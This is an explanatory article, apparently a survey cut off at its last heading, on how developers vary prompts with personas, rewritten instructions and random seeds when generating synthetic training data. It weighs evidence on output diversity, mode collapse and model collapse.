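# Persona Prompts and Varied Prompts in Synthetic Training Data: Methods, Output Diversity and Effects on Model Character

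## Why model-written training data repeat themselves

Synthetic training data are texts written by a language model and used to train another model or a later version of the same one. A model can write examples in any quantity, while people write good ones slowly and must be paid. But a model that receives the same request many times tends to return the same few answers, so developers vary the request. They insert a short description of a person (a persona), have a model rewrite the instruction into harder or stranger forms, or fill slots in the prompt with random words. Whether varied requests produce varied texts is a disputed empirical question. Training an assistant on the words of thousands of imaginary people might also affect its character, either by removing the tics of the model that wrote the data or by blurring the manner and values the assistant should have.

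### Generator and student

Developers use one model, the generator, to write training data for another, the student. The developer sends the generator a prompt, stores the reply, repeats this many times, discards defective and duplicate texts, and trains the student on the rest. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short stories in the vocabulary of a small child, and trained very small models on them. For *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 1.09 million maths problems and GPT-4o to solve them, and trained a much smaller model, Qwen2-7B, on nearly all of the resulting problems and solutions.

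A student can learn from such texts in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it receives a prompt and an example answer, and training raises the probability it assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of that answer. Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has preferred. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, either directly from the pairs, as in direct preference optimisation, or through a second model trained to predict the raters' choices.

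Supervised fine-tuning teaches the student to reproduce whatever the answers contain, including stock phrases. In preference training, the student learns little from a phrase that appears in both answers of every pair, but a habit that raters like even slightly grows stronger. Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, so the typical generator has already been through both.

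### One prompt, ten thousand times

A developer who wants ten thousand maths problems might send the prompt "write a maths problem" ten thousand times. If the generator always picks the most probable next token, the developer gets the same problem every time. If it picks with some randomness, the problems differ, but many of the differences are likely to be in the names and numbers, such as Tom having twelve apples in one problem and Anna having fifteen in the next.

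Now the developer sends the prompt once with each of ten thousand personas. Ge and colleagues, who assembled a bank of a billion personas called Persona Hub, give examples of math problems generated this way. For a moving company driver, the generator asked whether a truck with a 15-gallon tank must refuel on a 200-mile round, which needs only arithmetic. For a chemical kinetics researcher, it asked how long a compound takes to decay to a quarter of its concentration, which needs a logarithm. For a musician, it asked for the period of two combined sine waves, which needs a greatest common divisor. The persona changed the mathematics in these three cases, but it does not always do so. For a linguist, the generator wrote a textbook exercise on overlapping sets, in which the items to count were conversations containing "How are you?" or "Thank you". Ten thousand personas therefore give ten thousand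 different prompts, but there may be fewer different problems.

### Why not simply raise the temperature?

A simpler remedy would be to make the generator choose more randomly. The usual control is the sampling temperature, T. At each step the model gives every token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the sampling program picks token *i* with a probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/T). At T = 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values concentrate probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and higher values spread it more evenly.

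Flattening the distribution makes unlikely tokens more probable whether or not they make sense, and far more of them are nonsensical than sensible. In a hypothetical case, one sensible token has a probability of 90%, nine other sensible tokens have 1% each, and ten thousand nonsensical tokens share the remaining 1%. At T = 1.5, the combined probability of the nine sensible tokens rises from 9% to 18%, as intended, but that of the nonsensical tokens rises from 1% to 43%. At T = 2, the nonsensical tokens reach 84%.

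*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 14 real models and traced the lack of variety to two faults. The models concentrate probability on a few valid tokens, and they scatter the other valid tokens among invalid ones far down the ranking. Cutting off the improbable tail therefore also removes much of the valid variety. These losses multiply over the length of a text. For a simplified model in which valid tokens rank first and probability falls geometrically with rank, the researchers proved a limit on what adjusting the temperature can achieve. If nearly every output must be valid, the model effectively uses at most about 2⁻ᵐ of the valid outputs, where *m* is the number of places where the text could validly continue in more than one way, so ten such places leave at most about a thousandth of the valid outputs in use.

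High temperatures are especially harmful in mathematics, because a single wrong digit spoils a solution. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) showed in *Control the Temperature* that accuracy in mathematical reasoning falls because of wrong continuations at sensitive positions in the text. Stories tolerate higher temperatures, but only up to a point. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) counts text as novel only if it is both original and good. By that measure, the novelty of one open model's output first rose with temperature and then fell, as the loss of quality outweighed the gain in originality.

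Raising the temperature can reduce repetition, but how much it helps seems to depend on the generator's training. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) tested an open model, OLMo 3 7B, at successive stages of its training. They had an automatic judge decide which of two stories was closer in plot to a third, and counted how often it chose the one by the same model. For the version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, this self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0. It hardly changed for the versions with preference training. The test covered a single family of small models and stopped at 1.0, but developers mostly use generators that have had preference training. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model trained specifically for variety was more varied at a temperature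 of 0.8 than its comparison model at 1.2. Eldan and Li reported in 2023 that stories remained very repetitive at high temperature, and they put random words into their prompts instead.

### How alike are two texts?

Most claims of this sort rely on a measure called embedding similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors **a** and **b**, which equals **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|).

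Cosine similarity is easy to calculate by hand when each text has only two numbers. Suppose "Time is a river" has the vector (3, 4), "The hours flow by like a stream" has (4, 3), and "Preheat the oven" has (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, so the dot product of any two is divided by 5 × 5 = 25. The two sentences about time have a similarity of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, while "Time is a river" and "Preheat the oven" have a similarity of (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

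Much of the similarity score between two answers to the same prompt comes from their shared topic, length and register, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the answers are nearly identical. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled a range of models at a temperature of 1.0, drawing fifty answers from each to each of 100 open-ended queries. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among the fifty exceeded 0.8, while answers to unrelated prompts score only about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the same team's data to examine pairs of answers that respond to one prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity for these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72.

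Some repetition remains after this correction. When Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p, a filter against improbable tokens, 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The repetition is therefore real, though smaller than the first figures suggest. Neither team had a usable set of human answers to the same prompts.

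### Mode collapse and model collapse

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give a few typical answers when many would be acceptable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked it for a random city anywhere in the world. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. One common explanation is typicality bias, human raters' preference for familiar text (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

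The river example is weaker than it looks, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus and a model that does so may be copying us faithfully. Stories are better evidence because we can compare the models' with human ones. Thennal and Hatzel took stories that amateurs had written for prompts on a Reddit forum, and gave the same prompts to ten models. When the reference was a human story, the automatic judge picked another human's story as the closer one in 30.8% of comparisons. For stories by models, it picked another story by the same model in 62.6% to around 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

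Model collapse is a different problem, despite the similar name. It is the loss of rare content when developers train models, over successive rounds, on the output of earlier models. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a cycle in which a first model learns from real data and produces samples, a second model learns from those samples and produces its own, and so on. Rare content can disappear because a sample may miss it by chance. Suppose one text in a thousand concerns kites, and each round trains on a thousand texts drawn from the previous model. The chance that a given round contains no texts about kites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens and models only reproduce what they have seen, no later model will mention kites.

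Mode collapse is visible in a single finished model when it is asked the same thing many times, whereas model collapse appears only after at least one round of training on model output. Mode collapse can contribute to model collapse, because a generator that favours rivers produces training data with too many rivers in it. The best-known paper on model collapse is Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Researchers have since used the term loosely. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions in the literature, from a fall in variance to the appearance of invented facts, and one of the eight is called "mode collapse" in older work. They also argue that the direst forecasts wrongly assume that developers discard all earlier data at every round,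 but they do take the loss of rare content seriously.

### Three things called a persona

The word "persona" can refer to three different things, and the effect of varied prompts on a model's character depends on which one the developer varies.

A persona can describe the person asking the question. Ge and colleagues gave the generator a description of a person and told it to guess a prompt that this person might write. For a moving company driver, it wrote a request for instructions on getting a grand piano down from a third-floor apartment. The ordinary assistant can then answer in its own voice. Ge and colleagues also used a persona to shape each maths problem, while GPT-4o wrote the solutions under the standard instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

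A persona can instead describe the answerer. For another kind of text, Ge and colleagues told the model to take on the persona and write an article from that person's knowledge and experience. The model opened one such article, on drought-resistant plants, with "As a horticulturist" and wrote in that persona's voice instead of the assistant's usual one.

The third sense is the finished assistant's character, the stable traits, values and manner that its developer intends it to show to everyone. A developer might want an assistant that speaks plainly and is candid about the limits of its knowledge. Whether a driver or a horticulturist asked about the piano, this assistant would give the steps, add that it cannot judge the staircase from a description, and recommend professional movers.

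Giving the asker ten thousand different personas shows the student model one character responding in ten thousand situations. If the personas belong to the answerer instead, the student learns to imitate ten thousand characters. Whether those characters affect its default behavior may depend on details such as whether the persona description stays in the training prompt. There is no good reason to expect the same result from both methods, so evidence about one should not be treated as evidence about the other.

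### Varied prompts, varied outputs and real users

"Diversity" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to prompts or to outputs. Varied prompts can produce similar outputs, as when a nurse and a truck driver both ask for a random city and both hear about Valparaíso. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) measured the two separately in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*. Instructions that a model wrote from personas were less diverse than instructions written by people. They also compared answers to the same prompt under detailed personas and under shortened versions, such as "a PR manager". The mean embedding similarity was 0.79, and they interpreted this as a high overlap in content. The figure can't be read on the scale given earlier because they used a different embedding model from Jiang's team.

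Training data should also cover what real users ask for. A set of ten thousand maths problems can be highly varied and still give a student model no practice at writing a condolence letter. Checking coverage requires a record of actual requests. Jiang and colleagues drew 26,070 open-ended queries from logs of conversations with GPT-4; 58.0% were for creative writing of some kind and 15.2% were for ideas or brainstorming, with some queries in several categories. This record is partial, since the team kept only English queries of 15 to 200 characters from single-turn conversations. A generator that matched it perfectly would still produce no requests in Hindi and none that included a ten-page contract.

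## Large banks of personas

Developers who vary prompts with personas need a large supply of them. Ge and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab automatically generated the billion personas in Persona Hub from web pages. Later projects start instead from census tables, chat logs or the posts of real social media users.

### Examples, topics or people

Ge and colleagues object to the two usual ways of varying prompts. In what they call instance-driven methods, the developer puts existing examples into the prompt, such as problems from a maths textbook, and asks for new ones. They argue that the new texts seldom go far beyond the original collection, which is usually small. In key-point-driven methods, the developer lists topics or concepts and asks for a text on each. Ge and colleagues consider a complete list impractical outside a narrow field such as mathematics, because it would have to include every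 concept at every level of detail.

They argue that personas avoid both limits. The web can supply almost any number of them, and the same persona fits almost any prompt, whereas a topic such as definite integrals is useful for little besides maths problems.

The argument is plausible, but Persona Hub uses seeds too, since every persona starts from a web page or another persona. Its advantage is its enormous seed collection. Ge and colleagues compared their student model with other finished models, not with students trained on the same number of problems made from examples or topic lists, so their results can't show that personas work better than the methods they criticise.

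### From web pages to a billion people

To build the bank, Ge and colleagues gave a language model a text from RedPajama v2, a public collection of web pages, and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike it. The model inferred a paediatric nurse who gives injections and keeps children safe and comfortable from a clinical guideline on injections for children, and an enthusiast who wants to try other mobile battle games from a poll about the genre. The researchers asked for descriptions as specific as possible, and detailed texts produced detailed personas. A textbook page on linear independence produced a maths enthusiast who is reviewing vector spaces.

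Ge and colleagues note that some people, such as children, beggars and behind-the-scenes film crew, leave few traces on the web. To create personas for such people, they gave the model each persona and asked who was in a close relationship with that person. A paediatric nurse, for example, led to a chronically ill child in her care, a colleague who supports families through medical procedures, and a pharmaceutical sales representative. They repeated this for six rounds, citing the theory that six steps of acquaintance connect any two people. The theory supports the method only loosely, because it concerns real acquaintances and a model may keep naming the same typical relations.

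These two steps produced billions of personas, many of them nearly identical. The researchers first removed duplicates by word overlap, which is the number of distinct words two descriptions share divided by the number that appear in either. They estimated it with a fast approximation called MinHash. The limit was 0.9, which is lenient for texts of one or two sentences. If two descriptions have twenty distinct words each, one is removed if they differ in one word (19 of 21 shared, or 0.90), but both stay if they differ in two (18 of 22, or 0.82). A second filter compared embeddings and removed personas with a cosine similarity above 0.9. After some simple quality rules, 1,015,863,523 personas remained, equal to about 13% of the world's population. The first public release held 200,000 of them, and 370 million expert personas followed in February 2025.

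Ge and colleagues suggest a stricter limit, such as 0.5, for a developer who needs only a million texts. There is some evidence that public banks contain far fewer distinct people than descriptions. Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk (2026), in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization*, pooled about 40 million descriptions from Persona Hub and three other public banks and applied the same two limits of 0.9. The word filter left 4.2 million, and the embedding filter, which used a different embedding model, left about one million. Some of the overlap may be between banks, so the reduction is only weak evidence of duplication within Persona Hub. A company that sells analytics for generative engine optimization funded the work, and neither the full collection nor the code is public.

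### One chemist, three prompts and three tasks

The simplest prompt contains only a task and a persona, such as "Create a challenging math problem with the following persona: a chemical kinetics researcher". Ge and colleagues used this form to generate 1.09 million maths problems, and argue that it gives the model the most freedom because no examples constrain its output.

A longer prompt gives example problems first, then asks for a similar one for the chemist. In the paper's illustration, one example is about vector spaces of strategies in volleyball and soccer, and another is about the geometry around a black hole. The examples make the new problem more likely to be of the required kind.

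The longest prompt also gives the persona behind each example. The sports problem is paired with a volleyball player who thinks her game takes more skill than soccer, and the black hole problem with a mathematician who simulates black holes. These pairs give the generator examples of how a problem relates to a person, which it can use when writing one for the chemist. Ge and colleagues consider this form the most effective, but the developer must first infer a persona for every example.

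The task can also change. When the prompt requested a maths problem, with the chemist as the persona of the asker, the model produced the decay question described earlier. With a rate constant of 0.5 per minute, the concentration falls to a quarter after ln 4 / 0.5, or about 2.8 minutes. Two mathematicians examined 200 of the harder problems in the collection and found seven invalid, for example because the conditions contradicted each other.

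In the user request, the chemist is again the one asking, and wants a laboratory procedure for measuring how temperature affects the breakdown of hydrogen peroxide and a way to calculate the activation energy from the results. When Ge and colleagues added examples to prompts of this kind, they took real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and had a model infer who might have written each one. They report that the resulting requests were closer to those of real users.

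An article written as the chemist would presumably open with "As a chemical kinetics researcher", like the horticulturist's, and the model would be answering in the chemist's persona. Ge and colleagues mention that a developer could instead ask for educational reading that the persona might enjoy. The chemist is then the reader, and the model writes in its own voice.

Ge and colleagues also reported that the maths problems were less alike than the personas used to generate them, and that a small student model trained on the problems did well on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They concede that the descriptions cover only the main facts about a person, leaving out details such as family background and life experiences. The mix of people is also uncontrolled, so if the web has more pages about machine learning than about plumbing, the bank will probably have more machine learning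 researchers than plumbers.

### Populations drawn from a census

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) introduced a bank of 100,000 records of invented Americans, designed to imitate the US population. Each record has six short descriptions of the same person, focused on work, sport, the arts and so on. NVIDIA counts each description as a persona, for a total of 600,000. By the same count, the American set had grown to six million by October 2025. The page for the whole collection, also titled *Nemotron-Personas*, lists sets for ten countries.

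NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes four stages:

1. A program draws five personality scores, for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each comes from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The program then replaces the scores with sentences, because a language model makes more of "exceptionally organized" than of the number 72.
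2. A statistical model trained on census tables, administrative records and surveys draws the demographic facts. It draws them in combination, so that a person's occupation fits her age and education. NVIDIA's example of what happens otherwise is a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for thirty years.
3. A language model reads the facts and the personality sentences and writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies.
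4. A language model turns all of this into the short descriptions.

The ages and occupations therefore come from real statistics, but a language model generates the hobbies and ambitions and can repeat its usual choices there. For example, a bank that matches the census exactly could still contain too many people who enjoy hiking.

NVIDIA uses the personas to train its own Nemotron models, mostly to generate the user's side of the training data. For practice conversations about using software tools, one model plays a user with a persona from the bank and another plays the assistant. The company also puts personas into prompts for logic puzzles and into requests that the assistant should learn to refuse. For a small Japanese model, however, NVIDIA says it anchored both the prompts and the assistant's responses to Japanese personas.

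NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) that it validated the American data against census distributions. This is evidence that the mix of people is representative, but not that a generator will write varied texts for them. NVIDIA asserts, without giving a measurement, that ten thousand customer queries written without personas would be variations on the same handful of people. In its notes on the extended American set, NVIDIA (2025) also lists preventing model collapse among the uses, but a match with the census cannot show that the data does this either.

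### Deeper profiles

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPPERSONA*, tried to put more detail into each profile. They first built a list of attributes a person can have. A model searched tens of thousands of chat exchanges, selected 62,224 questions and answers that revealed something personal, and extracted attributes from them. The researchers arranged these in a tree with 12 main branches and 8,496 nodes. For example, "vegan" is under food preference, which is under lifestyle.

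To create a person, their program draws age, gender, occupation and location from fixed tables, because a language model tends to default to the majority culture when it chooses these details. A model then infers the person's values and outlook, invents one to three episodes from their life, and derives hobbies from those episodes. Next, the program ranks the attributes in the tree by embedding similarity to the core facts, divides the ranking into thirds, and draws from the near, middle and far thirds in a ratio of 5:3:2, so that half the added attributes fit the person closely and a fifth are unexpected. The model fills in each attribute based on the profile so far, to keep the facts consistent.

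Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o count the explicit attributes in each profile. The average was 3.98 in Persona Hub, 38.50 in OpenCharacter, an earlier bank with longer profiles, and 50.92 in DeepPersona, which is well below the hundreds per person claimed in the paper's abstract. GPT-4o also rated the profiles' uniqueness on a scale of 1 to 5, giving Persona Hub 2.50 and DeepPersona 4.12. The team also reports that DeepPersona profiles helped GPT-4.1-mini personalise its answers, and that simulated citizens with these profiles came 31.7% closer to real answers on the World Values Survey, an international poll.

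*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise claims that more detailed profiles make simulated personalities more stable and more human. Neither result shows that more detailed profiles make training data more varied. Kambhatla's team found high overlap between answers generated with detailed and shortened personas, which suggests that much of the extra detail may not affect the output.

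### Profiles of real social media users

Invented life stories can contradict themselves and cannot be checked against a real person's life. Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) therefore based *SYNTHIA* on the posts of real users of Bluesky, a social network. They kept users with 100 to 1,000 posts over two years, because the model made things up when it had fewer posts and more would not fit into its input. They sampled about 3,000 of the roughly 650,000 users who remained. They removed names, contact details and replies to others, then had an open model, Gemma-3-27B, write a first-person life story from each user's posts. They also kept the record of who followed whom, which the other banks lack.

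A model judge found an average of 0.22 contradictions per story, compared with 0.96 for Anthology, an earlier method in which a model invents the whole life, and 0.05 for personas written by people. The judge agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time, but the gap between the two methods is wide. The stories are still partly invented. In a sample of 250, the posts supported about 75% of the claims when the model had more than 200 posts to work from, and 58% when it had fewer than 20.

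Rahimzadeh and colleagues intended the stories for models to use when answering surveys as the people described. They compared the models' responses with two Pew Research Center surveys, measuring how far answers would have to shift along the scale for the two distributions to match. On one survey, Synthia and Anthology both scored 0.35. On the other, Synthia scored 0.38 and Anthology 0.43. The human reference figures were 0.06 and 0.08, so the choice of bank mattered much less than the remaining difference between models and people. The team warns that early users of a single platform may not be typical, and its filter kept only English posts.

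### 8.3 billion structured records

In August 2026, *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) passed Persona Hub in size with 8.3 billion records, roughly one for every person alive. It describes people using a fixed set of 1,290 fields, such as age bracket, English proficiency and risk tolerance, each with a limited set of values. A developer can therefore search for, say, cautious people over 65 with poor English, which is difficult in a bank of free-text descriptions.

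A program fills in each synthetic record one entry at a time, picking a value *v* with probability proportional to π(*v*) × *r*(*v*) × *m*(*v*). π is how common the value is in the whole population, *r* raises or lowers the probability based on the entries already filled in, and *m* is 0 for impossible combinations and 1 for all others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that English proficiency is native for 5% of people, fluent for 10%, basic for 25% and absent for 60%. If the program has already drawn someone whose first language is English, it might multiply these values by 40, 2, 0.1 and 1, then set "absent" to zero because the combination is impossible. The remaining products, 2, 0.2 and 0.025, give probabilities of about 90%, 9% and 1%, so an English speaker with only basic proficiency is unusual but possible. Because the program can draw such records indefinitely, the designers chose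 the total of 8.3 billion rather than counting that many different people.

The public set is much smaller, at 999,847 records. Of these, 400,000 are synthetic and the rest come from human sources: 323,438 from Wikipedia biographies and the remainder from product reviews, existing surveys and 355 volunteers. The people on Wikipedia are not representative of the world's population, so Li and colleagues chose the synthetic records to bring the whole set closer to world figures for age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. They did not try to match other attributes, or combinations of attributes, to a real population.

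In 400 trials, the team assigned a simulated user one of two opposite forms of a trait, and its behaviour matched the assigned form in 366. Six people also rated how well 100 of the profiles drawn from human sources matched those sources, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5. The trials tested traits that the task was designed to bring out. When simulated users instead asked a chatbot for a meal plan and said how likely they were to follow it, none of the 82 profile entries tested had a statistically significant link to their answers after correction for the number of comparisons.

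Li and colleagues built MatrAIx to test products on simulated customers, not to write training data. A model playing a customer asks the questions in a chat but answers them in a questionnaire. Li and colleagues say that, even for product testing, human studies are still needed before anyone applies the results to real populations.

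## Rewritten instructions and randomly seeded prompts

Personas are one way to vary a prompt. Researchers published the best-known alternatives between 2022 and 2024, and developers still build on them. Each method varies some features of a text, such as topic, difficulty, form or voice, and leaves the rest largely to the model.

### Growing a pool from 175 tasks

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote by hand. They generated training data with a version of GPT-3 that had been trained only to continue text and could barely follow instructions, then trained the same model on that data.

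At each step, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 added new ones to the list. For each new instruction, GPT-3 then wrote an input, if the task needed one, and an output. Instructions that passed filters joined the pool and could serve as examples later. The examples, and therefore the prompt, changed from step to step. The pool eventually held 52,445 generated instructions.

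Classification tasks needed a different procedure. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote a correct sentence as the input, so the data contained few errors. The team therefore had the model list the possible labels first and then write an input for each. Later methods apply the same idea more widely by fixing a feature of the text before the model writes it.

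To keep out near-copies, the program rejected any instruction that scored 0.7 or more on ROUGE-L against one already in the pool. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. For texts of equal length, the score is the number of words in that series divided by the number in either text. "Translate this sentence into French" and "Translate this sentence into Finnish" share four of their five words and score 0.8, so the filter would reject the second, even though it tests knowledge of another language. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Compose some verses on the ocean" share only "the" and score 0.17, so both would stay.

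Self-Instruct mainly varies the topic and the type of task. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the examples had a valid instruction, input and output. Wang and colleagues expected the method to work best for tasks that are common in GPT-3's training text, and warned that repeated rounds could amplify social biases. The word filter does little to prevent either problem, because a pool can contain thousands of differently worded requests for the same few kinds of text.

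Later papers keep the core of the method and add to it. *SeRL* (2025) keeps the limit of 0.7 and adds a filter for difficulty. The model answers each new question several times, and the program drops the question if nearly all the answers agree or if hardly any do. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) runs generation and training together and uses the training logs to replace some of the seed tasks with new ones.

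### From "why bread rises" to injera

Self-Instruct gives the developer little control over how difficult the instructions are. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites an existing set of instructions over several rounds. The starting set was Alpaca, 52,000 examples that a Stanford team had generated with Self-Instruct.

In every round, the program picked one of six rewriting prompts at random for each instruction. Five made the instruction harder by adding a constraint, broadening or deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding data such as a table or code. The sixth produced a new instruction from the same field that was rarer but similar in length and difficulty. Most of the harder rewrites could add only 10 to 20 words, because the researchers thought that a set full of extremely complex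 instructions would make the student generalise less well.

An invented example shows how one instruction might change over four rounds:

| Round | Type of rewrite | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Explain why bread rises. |
| 1 | More specific concepts | Explain why a sourdough loaf made with rye flour rises less than one made with white wheat flour. |
| 2 | Added constraint | Explain, in words that a ten-year-old could follow, why a sourdough loaf made with rye flour rises less than one made with white wheat flour. |
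| 3 | More reasoning steps | The same, followed by: Then predict which loaf a longer rise would harm more, reasoning from how well each dough holds gas. |
| 4 | New instruction | Explain, in words that a ten-year-old could follow, why injera, a flatbread made from fermented teff batter, has holes on only one side. Then predict how the holes would change if the cook turned it over halfway through. |

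The first three rewrites change the difficulty and form of the question, but a good answer to each version still explains how dough traps gas. The fourth changes the topic, though only within baking. Since all six prompts are equally likely, an instruction has about a 48% chance, or (5/6)⁴, of never receiving the new-topic prompt in four rounds. Nearly half of the instructions should therefore keep their original subject, so the range of topics in the final set depends heavily on the starting set. The researchers judged by eye, from a scatter plot of embeddings, that their instructions were more spread out than Alpaca's.

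ChatGPT rewrote the instructions and answered them. The program then discarded a rewrite if any of four things had happened:

- ChatGPT judged that the new version had the same requirements and depth as the old one.
- The answer contained "sorry" and was shorter than 80 words, which the researchers took as a sign that the instruction was too hard for the model.
- The answer consisted only of punctuation and very common words.
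- The new version had copied phrases such as "rewritten prompt" from the rewriting prompt.

When a rewrite failed, the old instruction returned to the pool and was tried again in the next round. Four rounds on 52,000 instructions could produce at most 208,000 rewrites. The final set held about 250,000 instructions including the originals, so roughly 95% of the rewrites must have passed.

These checks catch empty rewrites but not confusing ones, since none tests whether a person could understand the new instruction. The rule about "sorry" would also remove most short refusals, which a developer may want the assistant to learn. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) found that student models did worse when the rewritten instructions became too complex and hard to understand. It also found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced more useful instructions than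 a 70-billion-parameter one when each was used as the rewriter.

### Random words and drawn attributes

In both Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct, the model chooses the new topic, so it can fall back on its usual topics. Seeded variation limits that choice by using a program to draw words or attributes at random and put them into the prompt before the model writes anything.

Eldan and Li used this method for the children's stories in TinyStories. Suppose a developer has lists of 500 nouns, 500 verbs and 500 adjectives, and each prompt requires the story to include one word from each list. That gives 500³, or 125 million, possible prompts. If a prompt requires "kite", "borrow" and "purple", the story will probably have a kite in it, which it otherwise might not.

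Random words in a prompt mainly vary a story's subject matter and leave the plot to the model. One story might have a girl lose her purple kite, borrow another and learn to share, and the next might have a boy do the same with a green bucket. The model can also satisfy the prompt by mentioning a required word in passing.

Attributes give the developer more control. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023) introduced AttrPrompt, a method for generating texts to train classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. A plain prompt for a news article would specify only its category. The AttrPrompt version also has slots for the subtopic, the minimum and maximum number of words, and the writing style, which vary the article's topic, form and voice, respectively.

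The developer has to decide in advance which attributes need a slot, and the model will follow its usual habits for any attribute without one. If no slot controls how an article opens, a hundred articles on different subtopics may all open the same way. Random draws can also produce combinations that make little sense, such as a humorous article about a fatal accident, unless the developer rules them out.

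### How many texts can 600 prompts produce?

Developers often describe the variety of such a scheme by counting its combinations. A small grid for news articles might have 10 subtopics, 4 styles, 3 length ranges and 5 locations, which combine into 600 prompts.

If the generator always picks the most probable token, each prompt gives exactly one text. The 600 prompts can therefore give at most 600 different texts, and fewer if some prompts give the same text. For example, if changing the location doesn't change the text and two of the four styles give identical results, the prompts give 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 different texts.

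More likely, the generator would change only the town's name for each new location. The 600 prompts would then give 90 × 5 = 450 texts that are not identical, but a reader would find only 90 different articles. Adding a slot with ten possible publication dates would raise the number of prompts to 6,000 but might add no new articles.

With random sampling, the same prompt can give several texts, so the upper limit on the number of different texts becomes the number of times the developer calls the model.

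### An empty user turn

Developers can also get varied instructions without varying the prompt. A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed template, with markers that open and close the user's turn and then open the assistant's. *Magpie* (2024) gave a finished assistant model only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because the model has learned to continue conversations in this format, it writes a message that a user might plausibly send, such as the paper's example, "What material should I use to build a nest?" The developer then puts the message into the complete template and stores the assistant's answer.

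Magpie needs no seed tasks, personas or slots, and all of its variety comes from random sampling. Assistants often repeat themselves when they answer, but the user messages they generate may stay more varied, possibly because fine-tuning mainly shapes the answers. Magpie's questions vary in topic and form, while its answers keep the assistant's ordinary voice.

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PiKa*, compared a set of Magpie data called Magpie-Pro with their own set of 30,000 examples, for which GPT-4o wrote each instruction from a different Persona Hub persona. The average distance between each instruction's embedding and its nearest neighbour's was 0.598 for Magpie-Pro and 0.497 for PiKa, where a larger distance means less repetition. Yin and colleagues describe the two sets as comparable in diversity, but on this measure Magpie-Pro's instructions, which were written without personas,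 were less repetitive. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personas, because the team also selected PiKa's instructions for difficulty, and long expert questions may naturally have more similar embeddings.

Magpie's clearer weakness is that its questions are easy. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of Magpie-Pro's instructions at 2.65 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.39 for PiKa. A version of PiKa made without personas scored only 3.11, which suggests the personas helped make the questions harder. The developer also can't directly control what a Magpie question is about, so rare subjects will probably stay rare.

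### Drawing first, writing second

Current pipelines combine several of these methods. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's open-source software for building such pipelines. The developer defines the data set as a table. A program fills some columns with randomly drawn values, a language model fills others using the values already in the row, and others hold the results of quality checks. Greco and colleagues recommend giving the model concrete conditions in this way instead of telling it to "be diverse".

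One pipeline generates examples for training models to turn plain-language requests into database queries. It first randomly picks attributes such as the industry, the difficulty, the style of the request and the kind of errors in the database. Language models then write the request, the database and the query in separate steps. Of 300,000 candidate examples, 96,500 passed the pipeline's checks.

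Such heavy filtering can unbalance a carefully drawn set of requests. Suppose half of the drawn requests are easy and half are hard, and 50% of the easy ones but only 14% of the hard ones pass. Then 32% pass overall, about the same share as in NVIDIA's pipeline, but hard requests make up only 22% of the finished set. Greco and colleagues also warn that filtering can remove difficult or rare cases, and that random draws don't guarantee that the data match real tasks. They advise developers to examine rejected examples as well as accepted ones.

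### One question in many wordings

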